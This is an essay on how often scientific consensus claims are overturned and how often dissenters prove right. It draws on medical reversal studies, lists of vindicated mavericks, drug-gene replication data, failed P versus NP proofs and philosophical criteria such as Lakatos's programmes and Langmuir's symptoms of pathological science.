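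The reviewers also counted trials rather than practices, so a practice can appear more than once, as heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine does. A trial can also fail to show a benefit that exists. One of the 396 reversals concerns yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In a British trial, the women invited for screening had a 17 per cent lower death rate from breast cancer over about 11 years. The margin of error ran from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher, so the reviewers counted the trial as negative. In 2024 the main American advisory panel on screening went back to recommending mammograms from the age of 40.

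Counting only the reversals that a systematic review has confirmed leaves 209 of the 1,644 trials in the general journals (13 per cent) and 20 of the 495 in the cancer journals (4 per cent), although many of the other reversals had no review. So a doctor who says that an established treatment doesn't work, when other researchers doubt it enough to run a trial, may have between a 1 in 25 and a 1 in 4 chance of being right. That is much better than Benveniste's chance of overturning the molecular theory of matter, and the doctor has to defend only the claim that the treatment doesn't work.

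### Why treatments fail more often than theories

Part of the gap comes from the definition of "established". Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials, even occasionally. One of their reversals concerns wearable activity trackers for weight loss. Dieters who wore one lost 3.5 kilograms in two years, while those who recorded their own activity on a website lost 5.9. Specialists probably never reached near-unanimous agreement that trackers work, so this trial probably didn't overturn a consensus.

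But there is also a real difference in how much testing comes first. Doctors often adopt a treatment because it makes biological sense, or because patients who received it seemed to do better. The cancer practices in Haslam and colleagues' review had been in use for a median of 9 years before the trial that reversed them, and in one case for 50. Most had little published research behind them when doctors adopted them. Hormone replacement therapy was among the most commonly prescribed treatments of the 1990s, partly because women who took it had less heart disease, but those women also tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. When researchers assigned the hormones at random, they found a mixture of harms and benefits that did not justify using the hormones to prevent chronic disease.

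Clinical experience is a poor way to detect such mistakes. Suppose a treatment kills 2 of every 100 patients who receive it. A doctor who treats 50 a year will see about one extra death a year, and will probably never notice it among the deaths that would have happened anyway.

Mistakes in basic physical theory are easier to notice than mistakes about medical treatments. If physicists had the charge of the electron wrong by 10%, calculations would fail in thousands of laboratories and factories, even where nobody was testing it. Hardly anything else in science depends on whether stockings prevent clots after a stroke, so doctors could be wrong about that for decades without causing problems in other work. For the same reason, a medical reversal rarely damages the theory behind the treatment. Doctors no longer believe that stockings help these patients, but they still believe that blood clots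 more easily when it flows slowly.

The rate presumably varies among theories too. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* argues that total reversals are rare except in two circumstances. The first is when a field is young and its members are just getting instruments good enough to test their early beliefs. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, for example, failed to detect the aether in 1887, only 13 years after Britain's first specialist physics society was founded. The article says the last such upheaval in particle physics was arguably the discovery, 70 years later, that the weak force distinguishes left from right.

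The second circumstance is political pressure for a definite answer. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a "FACT" that COVID-19 is not airborne. Specialists in airborne particles objected within days, and the organisation changed its position in stages, accepting in December 2021 that the virus can spread through the air. Many of the scientists who knew most about how particles travel had never agreed with the official position, so this is a poor example of an overturned consensus.

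## How often dissenters prove right

If 5 per cent of consensus claims are false, dissenters may still be right much less than 5 per cent of the time, because they can attack a true claim or propose a wrong replacement for a false one. For decades, enthusiasts have collected the names of dissenters who proved right, but hardly anyone has counted all the dissenters.

### Lists of vindicated mavericks

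Bill Beaty, an American engineer, compiled a widely shared list of scientists whom the establishment supposedly ridiculed before accepting their ideas. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about science, checked the list's first ten entries in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on Slate Star Codex. The list is roughly alphabetical, so the first ten are probably typical.

| Scientist | Beaty's account | What Alexander found | Points |
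|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius | His theory that dissolved salts contain charged atoms seemed crazy, and he barely got his degree | His examiners doubted it, but leading chemists competed to work with him | 0 |
| Hans Alfvén | Astronomers derided his view that electrically charged gas matters as much as gravity in space | They ignored him for thirty years, and he was mostly right | 1 |
| John Baird | British scientists called him a swindler when he showed them television | No sign of this; a witness recalled that they were "absolutely flabbergasted" | 0 |
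| Robert Bakker | Everyone knew that dinosaurs were cold-blooded | His professor at Yale already thought otherwise | 0 |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | Their boss stopped their work on the transistor | Beaty had already admitted mixing up two stories | 0 |
| J Harlen Bretz | Geologists scorned his claim that a huge flood had carved part of Washington State | Basically true | 1 |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | The astronomer Arthur Eddington discredited his work on black holes | Eddington did attack it, but other leading physicists quietly backed him | ½ |
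| Ernst Chladni | Scientists thought meteorites were a peasant superstition | They did, but most accepted his theory within ten years | ½ |
| Francis Crick and James Watson | Superiors told them to stop working on DNA | This was academic politics, and nobody ridiculed them | 0 |
| Christian Doppler | Physicists bitterly opposed his theory for twenty years | No sign of this; another scientist confirmed the effect within three years | 0 |

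The points add up to three out of ten, and Alexander concludes that only about a third of the entries fit the pattern. Most of the others faced doubt only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect, or belonged to a sizeable minority. He guesses that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. Beaty replied, and Alexander answered without changing his scores. Because the sample is only ten entries, the share for the whole list could be anything from about 7 to 65 per cent.

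Alexander was also looking for persecuted geniuses, who aren't quite the same as vindicated dissenters. Arrhenius counts as vindicated, though he was never an outcast, because he contradicted what most chemists believed about atoms and they came to agree with him. Baird doesn't count, because he built a machine and didn't dispute any scientific consensus. Counting vindicated dissent instead of ridicule would probably raise the score to four or five out of ten.

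A physicist's blog post, *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), puts the number of ridiculed geniuses who overturned an orthodoxy much lower: "To a truly excellent approximation, this never happens." The physicist could think of only one possible modern case, Wegener, and admitted to knowing very little about him. Alfvén and Bretz are two others, but a few dozen names from two centuries of science would still be a tiny share of all the people who have disagreed with their colleagues.

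Some people also wrongly believe that they are defying a consensus. In 2009, Alexander began worrying that many published findings would not hold up when repeated, and thought he had noticed something scientists had missed. But the medical researcher John Ioannidis had made the argument in 2005, and in a later poll by *Nature*, by Alexander's account, 90 per cent of scientists called the problem a crisis and 3 per cent did not. It would be a mistake to count Alexander as a vindicated dissenter, because he agreed with the specialists.

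The selection of subjects in books about mavericks is much like Beaty's. In Was Darwin Wrong's review of the collection *Rebels, Mavericks, and Heretics in Biology*, the reviewer complains that scientists apparently had to start as rebels and end up accepted to be included. The reviewer found only four whom the editors seemed to regard as unsuccessful. One was Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, so even a scientist who seems to count as unsuccessful in such a book can have been right about something very important.

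### Nobel laureates who met resistance

The physicist Juan Miguel Campanario collected cases more carefully. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), he used autobiographies, Nobel lectures and other accounts by the laureates. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries had met scepticism from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees over work that later won the prize.

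A few of them were clearly dissenters. Thomas Cech found that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can speed up reactions as an enzyme does, at a time when biochemists believed all enzymes were proteins. All three referees at *Nature* objected when he described this with words like "catalysis". In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding the matching sequence in the cell's own DNA. He did the work anyway. When he applied again in 1984, their reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

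But many of the rejections had nothing to do with a consensus. In 1937 *Nature* turned down Hans Krebs's report of the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy, because the journal already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks. Another journal printed the report within two months. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins as too "physical". A referee thought the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough". Campanario also accepts that some rejections were justified. For example, a referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of an effect, and Laughlin later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on it.

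Campanario warns that his sample was not systematic and that the results don't apply to laureates in general. Even a complete survey of laureates would not give a success rate for dissenters. Like the argument from Galileo, it would leave out everyone whom the same journals rejected and who never won a prize. Leading journals reject most submissions, so nearly every scientist, right or wrong, has had a paper rejected.

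### Why rival claims do worse than bare denials

Rival claims that exclude one another have to share the chance that the consensus claim is false. If that chance is *p* and there are *n* rivals, then:

P(rival 1) + P(rival 2) + … + P(rival *n*) ≤ *p*

Dividing both sides by *n* gives the limit on the average:

average probability of a rival claim ≤ *p*/*n*

If *p* is 5 per cent and there are 20 rivals, their average chance of being right is at most 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. Someone who says only that the consensus claim is false has a 5 per cent chance of being right.

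The average reaches *p*/*n* only if one of the 20 rivals is certain to be right whenever the consensus is wrong. If there is an even chance that nobody has thought of the true theory yet, the average falls to 0.125 per cent. The rivals' chances can also be unequal. One well-supported rival might have a 4 per cent chance while the other 19 share the remaining 1 per cent.

The rivals' claims must also be incompatible. Wegener and Holmes disagreed about what moves the continents, but they agreed that the continents move. Lykoudis and Marshall both held that ulcers involve an infection. A dissenter who makes a less specific claim therefore shares the available probability with fewer competitors. The claim that an infection causes most ulcers, for example, was always more likely to be right than one that also named the organism.

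Basic physics seems to attract many challengers. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) report in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* that after physicists announced the detection of gravitational waves in 2016, critics outside the mainstream offered other interpretations within days, and at least two full papers appeared on viXra. Some challengers have strong credentials. Campanario and Martin (2004), in *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, list a former president of the Canadian Association of Physicists who rejected relativity and a professional astronomer who collected evidence against the big bang. The two attacked different theories, so both could have been right.

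The success rate also depends on whether one counts claims or people. If a thousand people deny the same false claim, all of them are right, but they account for only one successful claim. If they propose a thousand incompatible replacements, at most one person is right about the replacement.

### A measured rate for drugs and genes

The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from a narrow part of biology. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans collected 51,292 published claims that a drug makes a particular human gene more or less active. They compared these with results from a US government programme in which robots had treated human cells with thousands of substances and measured the effects on genes. Loyalty to a theory and pressure to publish did not influence the robots' measurements. A claim counted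 as confirmed if the robots measured an effect in the same direction.

Because there are only two directions, guessing would match the robots' results about half the time. The published claims matched only slightly more often, in 55.6 per cent of cases. But many drugs' effects on a gene varied with the type of cell or the dose, so Danchev and colleagues concentrated on the 21,181 claims for which the robots' experiments showed a consistent effect. They sorted these by how well other papers supported them.

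| Support in published papers | Claims compared | Matches relative to chance | Approximate share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (6.9 supporting papers on average) | 136 | 45.5% more | 73% |
| High (3.3 supporting papers on average) | 406 | 34.5% more | 67% |
| Moderate | 1,908 | 16.2% more | 58% |
| Low (nearly all from one paper) | 18,688 | 19.0% more | 60% |
| Not supported (more evidence against than for) | 43 | 28.9% fewer | 36% |

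The last column is based on a chance rate of 50 per cent. The robots' results generally matched claims with more support more often, so agreement among papers was some evidence for a claim, but they contradicted about 27 per cent of the best-supported claims. An earlier version, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2018), *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, uses a statistical model to estimate this figure at about 20 per cent.

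When only two directions are possible and the usual view is wrong, the opposite view must be right. So a biologist who contradicted a well-supported claim of this kind would have agreed with the robots 20 to 27 per cent of the time. The biologist would probably have been right less often than that, because the robots made mistakes. If every published claim were correct and the robots got one direction in five wrong, they would still disagree with 20 per cent of the claims.

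The 43 unsupported claims are closer to dissent, because each is a minority finding. For instance, one paper might report that a drug makes a gene more active while several others report the opposite. These claims matched the robots' results about 36 per cent of the time. Danchev and colleagues call this significantly worse than chance, but their margin of error runs from 62 per cent fewer matches than chance to 17 per cent more, which includes no difference. The true share of matches could be anywhere from about 19 to 58 per cent.

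Papers disagreed about far more than 43 claims. Danchev and colleagues found 3,154 claims that some papers supported and others opposed. Usually there was just one opposing finding. They counted a claim and its opposite separately, so the same dispute can appear twice. In most of these disputes, neither side had a clear enough lead for the other to count as a minority.

Even where there was a clear majority, a minority finding isn't the same as dissent, because the researchers who reported it had not argued that their colleagues were wrong. They may not have known of the other papers, or may have thought that both results were right for different kinds of cell. There was also usually no consensus to reject, since 89 per cent of all the claims rested on a single paper. And someone who reports the opposite direction has only one competitor, while a new theory of gravity may have hundreds. Dissenters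 in other fields should therefore expect to be right much less than 36 per cent of the time.

Danchev and colleagues also looked at who had done the research. For 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, they measured how far a few authors dominated the papers on each claim. Going from the least to the most dominated group of authors cut the odds of matching the robots by 64 per cent. If a claim had a 75 per cent chance of matching at one extreme, a similar claim would have about a 52 per cent chance at the other:

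3 × 0.36 = 1.08, which is a probability of 1.08/2.08 ≈ 52%

A claim widely supported by such a close-knit community did no better than one reported in a single paper. Researchers who work together also agree more. Two papers on the same drug and gene reported effects in the same direction 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author, and 88.9 per cent if they didn't. This fits Miller's view that agreement is better evidence when it comes from independent sources. It also means dissenters should be right more often when a few laboratories built the consensus together, although nobody has measured this outside studies of genes.

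### Every known attempt at one problem

To estimate a more typical failure rate, we need a list that includes both successful and failed attempts. Computer scientists have such a list for P versus NP, a famous open question. It asks whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A correct answer would win a $1 million prize.

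The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected claimed answers to the P versus NP question on *The P-versus-NP page*. The page had 116 numbered entries, going back to 1986, when he last revised it in September 2016. None has settled the question. The only paper there that specialists had checked and accepted, by Mihalis Yannakakis, showed why the first approach on the list could never work. One entry is an obvious joke, and a few claim less than a full answer, such as evidence for one answer in a restricted setting.

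According to Wikipedia's *Talk:P versus NP problem*, 62 of the claimed proofs were meant to show that P equals NP, and most of the rest that it does not. Whichever answer is right, dozens of authors reached the wrong one. In 2012 one of them announced a proof that the classes differ, in 2015 a proof that they are the same, and in 2016 another proof that they differ.

If 1 attempt in 40 succeeded, the chance of 116 failures in a row would be only about 5 per cent. The success rate is therefore probably below 2.5 per cent. The thousands of failed entries for the Fermat prize before Wiles's proof suggest that it is far lower.

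Not all of these authors were dissenters, however. Most specialists expect that P and NP differ, so the authors who claimed to prove this agreed with them, though their proofs were wrong. The others contradicted a conjecture that is widely believed but unproven. Woeginger's list may also be incomplete, since he relied partly on people sending him links.

No one has carefully checked every entry, either. There are published refutations of some, and one author announced within a month that his own method did not work. But a specialist writing in Computational Complexity's *debunking proofs* (2009) no longer visits websites that claim to have a proof, and says that refuting them is not worth the time for most people in the field. He did read one paper whose author said only that he might have a proof. The paper argued that a certain route-finding problem is hard, but the same argument applied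 equally well to a similar problem that computers can solve easily, so it had to contain a mistake.

Ignoring the rest is probably sensible. But specialists then assume some attempts are wrong because most are, without having found the error, and they would miss a correct proof if it looked like the others.

### Missing cases on both sides

Counts of dissenters who proved right leave out true claims whose proponents gave up or never got a hearing. One Swedish group gave up after finding only 46 human chromosomes, and we know about it because other researchers later found the same number and published it.

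Scientists also keep quiet about their disagreements. Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli supported Chandrasekhar's theory of collapsing stars in private, according to Alexander, but did not want to offend Eddington. An observer at the time would have seen one young man contradicting a famous astronomer. Danchev and colleagues suspect that biologists similarly withhold results that contradict earlier papers. In their sample, 93 per cent of published findings agreed on a drug's effect, but the robots found a consistent effect for only 41 per cent of the drug-gene pairs. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that biologists often leave contradictory results unpublished.

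Dissenters who do publish often can't get anyone to examine their work. Campanario and Martin, who are sympathetic to dissenters, contacted dozens of well-qualified critics of accepted physics. Few had been attacked, probably because few were prominent enough to seem a threat. They mostly wanted a fair examination, which they could not get. Checking someone else's unorthodox theory can take days, and if the theory proves right, most of the credit goes to the person who proposed it.

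Collins and colleagues report why gravitational wave physicists said they ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, found the style wrong, and thought the paper looked like one more tired attack on relativity. Ignoring papers for these reasons is a reasonable way to save time when most such papers are worthless, but none of the reasons would distinguish a correct paper by an unknown author from an incorrect one.

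So both true and false dissent go missing, and the effect on the success rate depends on which goes missing more often:

recorded odds of success = true odds × (share of right claims recorded ÷ share of wrong claims recorded)

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 dissenting claims are right, a rate of 0.2 per cent. If historians record half of the right claims and 1 in 100 of the wrong ones, they will record 10 successes and about 100 failures. The success rate will appear to be about 9 per cent, roughly 45 times too high. If they instead record all of the wrong claims but still only half of the right ones, the rate will appear to be about 0.1 per cent, half the true figure.

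Historical collections almost certainly resemble the first case. Historians look for a claim's forerunners only when the claim has proved true, as they did with Lykoudis. These collections would understate how often dissenters are right only if true claims were lost more often than false ones, which seems very unlikely except where a government or company suppresses a particular claim.

Collections like Woeginger's are closer to the second case because they include failures as they happen. Their success rates are more likely to be too low, but probably not by a large factor. Each correct proof on his list that nobody has noticed would raise the success rate by 1 in 116.

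### Rates for different kinds of dissent

There is no single success rate for dissenters. The figures below differ by a factor of several hundred, and the lowest ones are judgements.

| Reference class | Share that prove right | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minority findings about a drug's effect on a gene | About 36% (19–58%) | Measured on 43 claims |
| Contradicting a well-supported claim about a drug and a gene | At most 20–27% | Measured, with an imperfect test |
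| Denying that an established treatment works, when researchers doubt it enough to run a trial | 4–24% | Measured in published trials |
| Claimed answers to P versus NP | 0 of 116, so probably below 2.5% | Measured, but not strictly dissent |
| Bare denial of a well-tested scientific claim | 1–5% | Judgement |
| A specialist's rival claim, with published data | 0.1–5% | Judgement |
| A fringe paper that would overturn basic physics | Below 0.1% | Judgement |

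The figure for bare denials comes from the lower estimates of how often consensus claims fail. It would be higher for claims in a young field and much lower for a claim like the existence of atoms.

The *p*/*n* limit gives a starting point for specialists' rival claims. If the consensus has a 1 to 5 per cent chance of being false and there are between 5 and 20 rivals, the average rival has at most a 0.05 to 1 per cent chance of being right. Specialists probably choose their targets better than chance and drop their worst ideas before publishing, which could easily make their chances several times higher. They include Wegener and Marshall, who proved right, as well as Benveniste, Duesberg and Fleischmann, who did not. Nobody has followed a random sample of such claims for 50 years, so a figure outside this range wouldn't be very surprising.

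The estimate for fringe physics is slightly better supported. Collins and colleagues report that moderators at arXiv, the main archive for physics papers, put about 30 papers a month into a "general physics" category, compared with about 3,500 in the specialist sections. Many of the authors have ordinary scientific backgrounds, but the moderators think other physicists needn't take the papers very seriously. The moderators reject perpetual motion machines and similar papers, so the category contains the better fringe papers. At 30 a month, 1,000 papers arrive in less than three years, so if 1 in 1,000 correctly overturned a basic theory and physicists noticed, physics would have a revolution about every three years, which it doesn't. However, many of the papers don't attempt anything so ambitious, and physicists might not notice one that succeeded.

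A pooled success rate for these groups would depend mostly on how many outsiders were counted. Suppose that 100 specialists each have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and 10,000 outsiders each have a 0.01 per cent chance. We would expect one success from each group, for an overall rate of about 0.02 per cent, which is a fiftieth of the specialists' rate and twice the outsiders'. Miller's "hundreds" of misguided contrarians for every Galileo and Shermer's "ten thousand" could therefore both be about right, if Miller was thinking of specialists and Shermer of outsiders.

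## What distinguished the dissenters who were right

If a specialist's rival claim has a 1 per cent chance of being right, raising it to even odds would take a combination of signs that is 99 times as common among dissenters who were right as among those who were wrong (a likelihood ratio of 99). Scientists, philosophers and historians have proposed more than a dozen signs, mostly after looking at a few famous cases. Each sign is missing from at least one dissent that proved right, and nearly all appear in at least one that failed.

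### Replication and new instruments

A real effect should get easier to see as more people measure it with better equipment, while an error tends to shrink when other laboratories remove its cause. Chapman University's *Dean's Diversion* (2015) goes further, stating that repeated experiments always strengthen a real new phenomenon and never strengthen a spurious one.

Other researchers replicated Marshall's finding. Thagard recounts that after Marshall spoke at a meeting in Brussels in 1983, several microbiologists began finding his bacterium in their own patients, and that by 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on it. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, had no replications. In 1934 she suggested that Enrico Fermi might have split uranium atoms when he thought he had made heavier elements. She was right, but other scientists ignored her, and nobody showed that uranium splits until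 the end of 1938. Ernest Hook, in *Scientific Dissent*, thinks the other scientists' initial scepticism was defensible.

Some failed claims gathered confirmations too. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the text of a 1953 talk, describes the Allison effect, which does not exist. From 1927 the American physicist Fred Allison claimed that he could identify a substance dissolved in water from a tiny delay in a magnetic field's effect on light passing through it. Journals printed hundreds of papers on the method, and its users announced several new elements. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist, spent three weeks learning it and then detected tritium, a form of hydrogen that does exist, but he could never repeat the result. Other scientists once made up 20 or 30 solutions and labelled them in secret, and Allison identified every one. Someone guessing between just two substances for each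 of 20 solutions would get them all right about once in a million attempts. Langmuir heard much of this second-hand, so some details of the secret test may be wrong.

New instruments are a promising sign because they may reveal evidence that supporters of the old view never had a chance to consider. Flexible endoscopes gave Warren samples from living stomachs, and he saw the bacteria clearly with a silver stain he had earlier used for the microbe that causes syphilis. Wegener had no comparable tools. New magnetic data on drift arrived in the 1950s but persuaded few geologists at first. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites one historian's explanation that most geologists didn't know enough about rock magnetism to appreciate the result.

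Allison's apparatus was also new, and supposedly registered delays of less than a billionth of a second. But as with N-rays, a person had to judge whether a faint light had become brighter. *H. pylori*, by contrast, is visible under both light and electron microscopes. Thagard cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that these rely on such different physical processes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both showed the same structure and it wasn't there. Results from a new instrument are therefore much stronger evidence when a second instrument that works on a different principle produces the same results.

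### Predictions and separate lines of evidence

If a theory is false, a precise and surprising prediction from it will probably fail. Vine and Matthews predicted magnetic stripes on the sea floor, and oceanographers found them. Wegener was right that continents move, but his measurable claim about Greenland's speed was wrong.

In 1929 Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia University, reported that about 80 per cent of alpha particles (helium nuclei) sent through a stream of electrons captured an electron, but only at certain voltages. These voltages matched the predictions of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom to a hundredth of a volt, and Davis said that they had found the first ones before they knew what the theory predicted. Langmuir visited the laboratory and asked an assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes, who was counting flashes on a screen. From then on Barnes's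 counts were unrelated to the voltage. In 1931 Davis and Barnes reported that they could not reproduce the effect.

Chance would hardly ever produce a match to a hundredth of a volt, but a false theory can also seem to succeed because the experimenter expects the answer or someone leaks it. Suppose this happens in 1 in 20 experiments of a certain kind. Then a successful prediction has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, however precise the match:

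P(success if true) ÷ P(success if false) ≤ 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The same limit applies to Allison's one-in-a-million result. A prediction is therefore stronger evidence when the people checking it don't expect it to succeed.

Separate lines of evidence offer some protection against such errors, because a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Wegener drew evidence from fossils, rocks and ancient climates. But in 1984 Marshall and Warren had little more than a correlation in one group of patients to link the bacterium with ulcers. Thagard calls the evidence for that link in the mid-1980s meagre.

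Several lines of evidence supported mitogenetic rays, but the rays were not real. In about 1923 the Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch reported that a growing onion root gives off rays that change the growth of another root nearby. The rays apparently passed through quartz but not glass, as some ultraviolet light does. Other researchers reported rays from many other living things, and used photoelectric cells and photographic plates as well as roots to detect them. According to Langmuir, every signal was close to the limit of detection, and fewer than half of those who repeated the experiments confirmed the result. Someone who keeps trying detectors until one gives a faint positive result can collect many lines of evidence for an effect that does not exist.

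Separate lines of evidence are unlikely to agree on an amount by accident. The widths of the magnetic stripes on the sea floor matched the dates of magnetic reversals that other researchers had worked out from lava on land. In cold fusion, the reported neutrons were about a billion times too few to account for the reported heat.

### Explaining the old view

If the consensus is wrong, something must have misled many competent people, and a dissenter who is right should eventually be able to say what it was. The bacterial theory of ulcers could explain why acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers and why the ulcers came back. The drugs reduced the acid that ulcers need, but left the infection. The theory's supporters could also answer the objection that the stomach is too acidic for bacteria, because *H. pylori* makes an enzyme that neutralises the acid around it.

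Wegener could not explain why the American surveyors' model of the crust worked so well if it was wrong. According to Oreskes in *Continental Drift*, he also had trouble answering Americans' fear of losing their main method of studying the past. Geologists inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that tropical animals had lived in the tropics, much as they do now, and that assumption might fail if continents and oceans had once been arranged differently.

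Duesberg explained the link between HIV and AIDS by saying that HIV was merely common among people whose drug use was making them ill, but the Vancouver study contradicted this. An even easier way to explain a consensus is to say that its supporters are biased or corrupt. Anyone can say this of any consensus, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it barely helps to tell whether a dissenter is right.

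### Mechanisms

A known mechanism connects a new claim to things scientists have already tested. The biologist Gunther Stent called a claim "premature" if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. He thought scientists could reasonably ignore such claims, and Hook largely agrees, because so many of them are false.

Hess's version of drift had a plausible mechanism, the circulation of hot rock, but Oswald Avery had none for his findings on DNA. In 1944 his group reported that DNA could transmit an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another, when most biologists believed that genes were made of protein. An enzyme that destroys DNA stopped the transmission, while enzymes that destroy protein did not. But nobody could see how DNA might carry so much information until James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in 1953.

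Theorists often find mechanisms for claims that turn out to be false. Arnold Sommerfeld, one of the leading theorists in Germany, worked out how electrons might be captured in the way Davis and Barnes described. Good theorists can find a mechanism for many things that don't happen, so a mechanism is weak evidence for a claim unless someone tests the mechanism separately.

Historians disagree about how much the lack of a mechanism hurt Wegener. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, writes that geologists rejected good evidence for drift "only because no one had devised an adequate mechanism". Oreskes disagrees. She describes Holmes's currents and two other proposed mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly suggested that radioactive heat periodically melts the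 rock beneath them. These proposals show that the problem was not simply a shortage of ideas, though Gould could answer that none of them was adequate at the time.

Henry Bauer (2002), in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct*, offers a related test based on how many of a claim's data, method and theory are new. In his scheme, ordinary science is not very new in any of the three, a scientific revolution is new in one, and a premature discovery like Wegener's is new in two. A claim that is new in all three is cut off from established knowledge. Bauer, a chemist sympathetic to dissenters, doesn't think even this proves a claim false, since natural history began that way.

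### Explanatory coherence

Paul Thagard has tried to combine several of these signs in a theory of explanatory coherence, which describes how well a set of statements hold together. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles:

1. If one statement coheres with another, the second coheres with the first, and the same goes for conflict.
2. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and with other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
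3. Hypotheses that explain similar things in similar ways cohere.
4. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Statements that contradict each other conflict.
6. Hypotheses that explain the same fact compete, unless something connects them.
7. A statement's acceptability depends on how well it coheres with all the others, and is lower if much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained.

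Thagard's computer program, ECHO, turns these principles into a network. Each statement has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted), which starts at 0. A positive link, normally with a weight of 0.04, joins statements that cohere, and a negative link of −0.06 joins those that conflict. A special unit with a fixed activation of 1 supports the observations. On each round, the program adds up the weighted activations of a statement's neighbours to get its net input, and then updates it:

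new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

That rule applies when the net input is positive. When it is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1). The program repeats this until the numbers stop changing.

If drift explains the fossils, the matching rocks and the traces of ice, while narrow land bridges explain only the fossils, then with these settings drift settles at about 0.62 and land bridges at about −0.24. Critics in the 1920s accepted two results that contradict Wegener's version of drift: the ocean floor is too strong for a continent to push through, and no known force could move one. Adding these results lowers drift to about −0.56 and raises land bridges to about 0.50.

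This toy example matches the analysis of the historical arguments in *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (Thagard and Nowak, 1988). Wegener's hypotheses cohered very well from his point of view, but from his opponents' they conflicted with much that people already knew. The program can show that both sides were reasoning sensibly, but it can't show who was right unless someone decides which statements to enter.

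Coherence is therefore weaker evidence that a dissenter is right than it seems. Supporters of cold fusion can make their theory coherent by attributing each negative result to badly prepared palladium. The second principle penalises extra assumptions, but only if the user admits that they are extra. ECHO's activations also aren't probabilities, so nobody can combine them with a base rate. Thagard correctly replies that a full probabilistic calculation needs many numbers that scientists rarely have.

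### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a theory by how it changes over time. He described scientists as working in research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members will not give up and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when results go against the programme. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away awkward results.

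Whether a research programme is progressive or degenerating should track the truth, because a false core idea will keep conflicting with the evidence, and each conflict will need a new excuse. Continental drift was progressive in the 1960s, when one idea about the sea floor led to successful predictions about magnetism, earthquakes and sediments. Its opponents' programme had been degenerating for some time. Oreskes calls the narrow land bridges they proposed in the 1930s "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

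Lakatos himself discussed a programme that looked bad for a century but was largely right. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and Prout's followers kept blaming such results on impure samples. In the early twentieth century, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. By contrast, the Allison effect looked progressive for several years because its users kept announcing new elements and isotopes.

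Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher, objected that Lakatos's distinction gives no practical advice. Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no time limit for recovery, so its members can always decide to wait. This is a good objection if the distinction is meant as a rule for when to give up a theory. It matters less if the distinction is only a sign of whether dissenters are right, because a sign only has to be more common in one group than in the other, and recoveries like Prout's seem to be rare.

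### Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science

Langmuir worked in the other direction and listed what he had seen in claims that failed:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and making the cause stronger does not make the effect larger.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or needs a great many measurements.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories contrary to experience.
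5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
6. The proportion of supporters rises to about half and then falls gradually to nothing.

N-rays fit nearly all of these. Blondlot reported that a brick left in the sun would store the rays, but that ten bricks had no more effect than one. He also claimed he could locate a beam to a tenth of a millimetre, although it came through slits 2 millimetres wide. When Wood asked how, Blondlot replied that N-rays did not follow the ordinary laws of science.

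Bauer argues that true discoveries show the symptoms too. Particle physicists need enormous numbers of measurements to find faint effects. Atomic clocks are accurate to ten decimal places or more. Modern cosmology includes black holes and 11-dimensional universes. Scientists commonly protect a theory with secondary adjustments, as Lakatos described. Bauer adds that the writer Richard Rhodes found that the symptoms fit Stanley Prusiner's Nobel-winning discovery of prions, which are infectious proteins. The sixth symptom requires belief to die out, but belief in parapsychology shows no sign of doing so.

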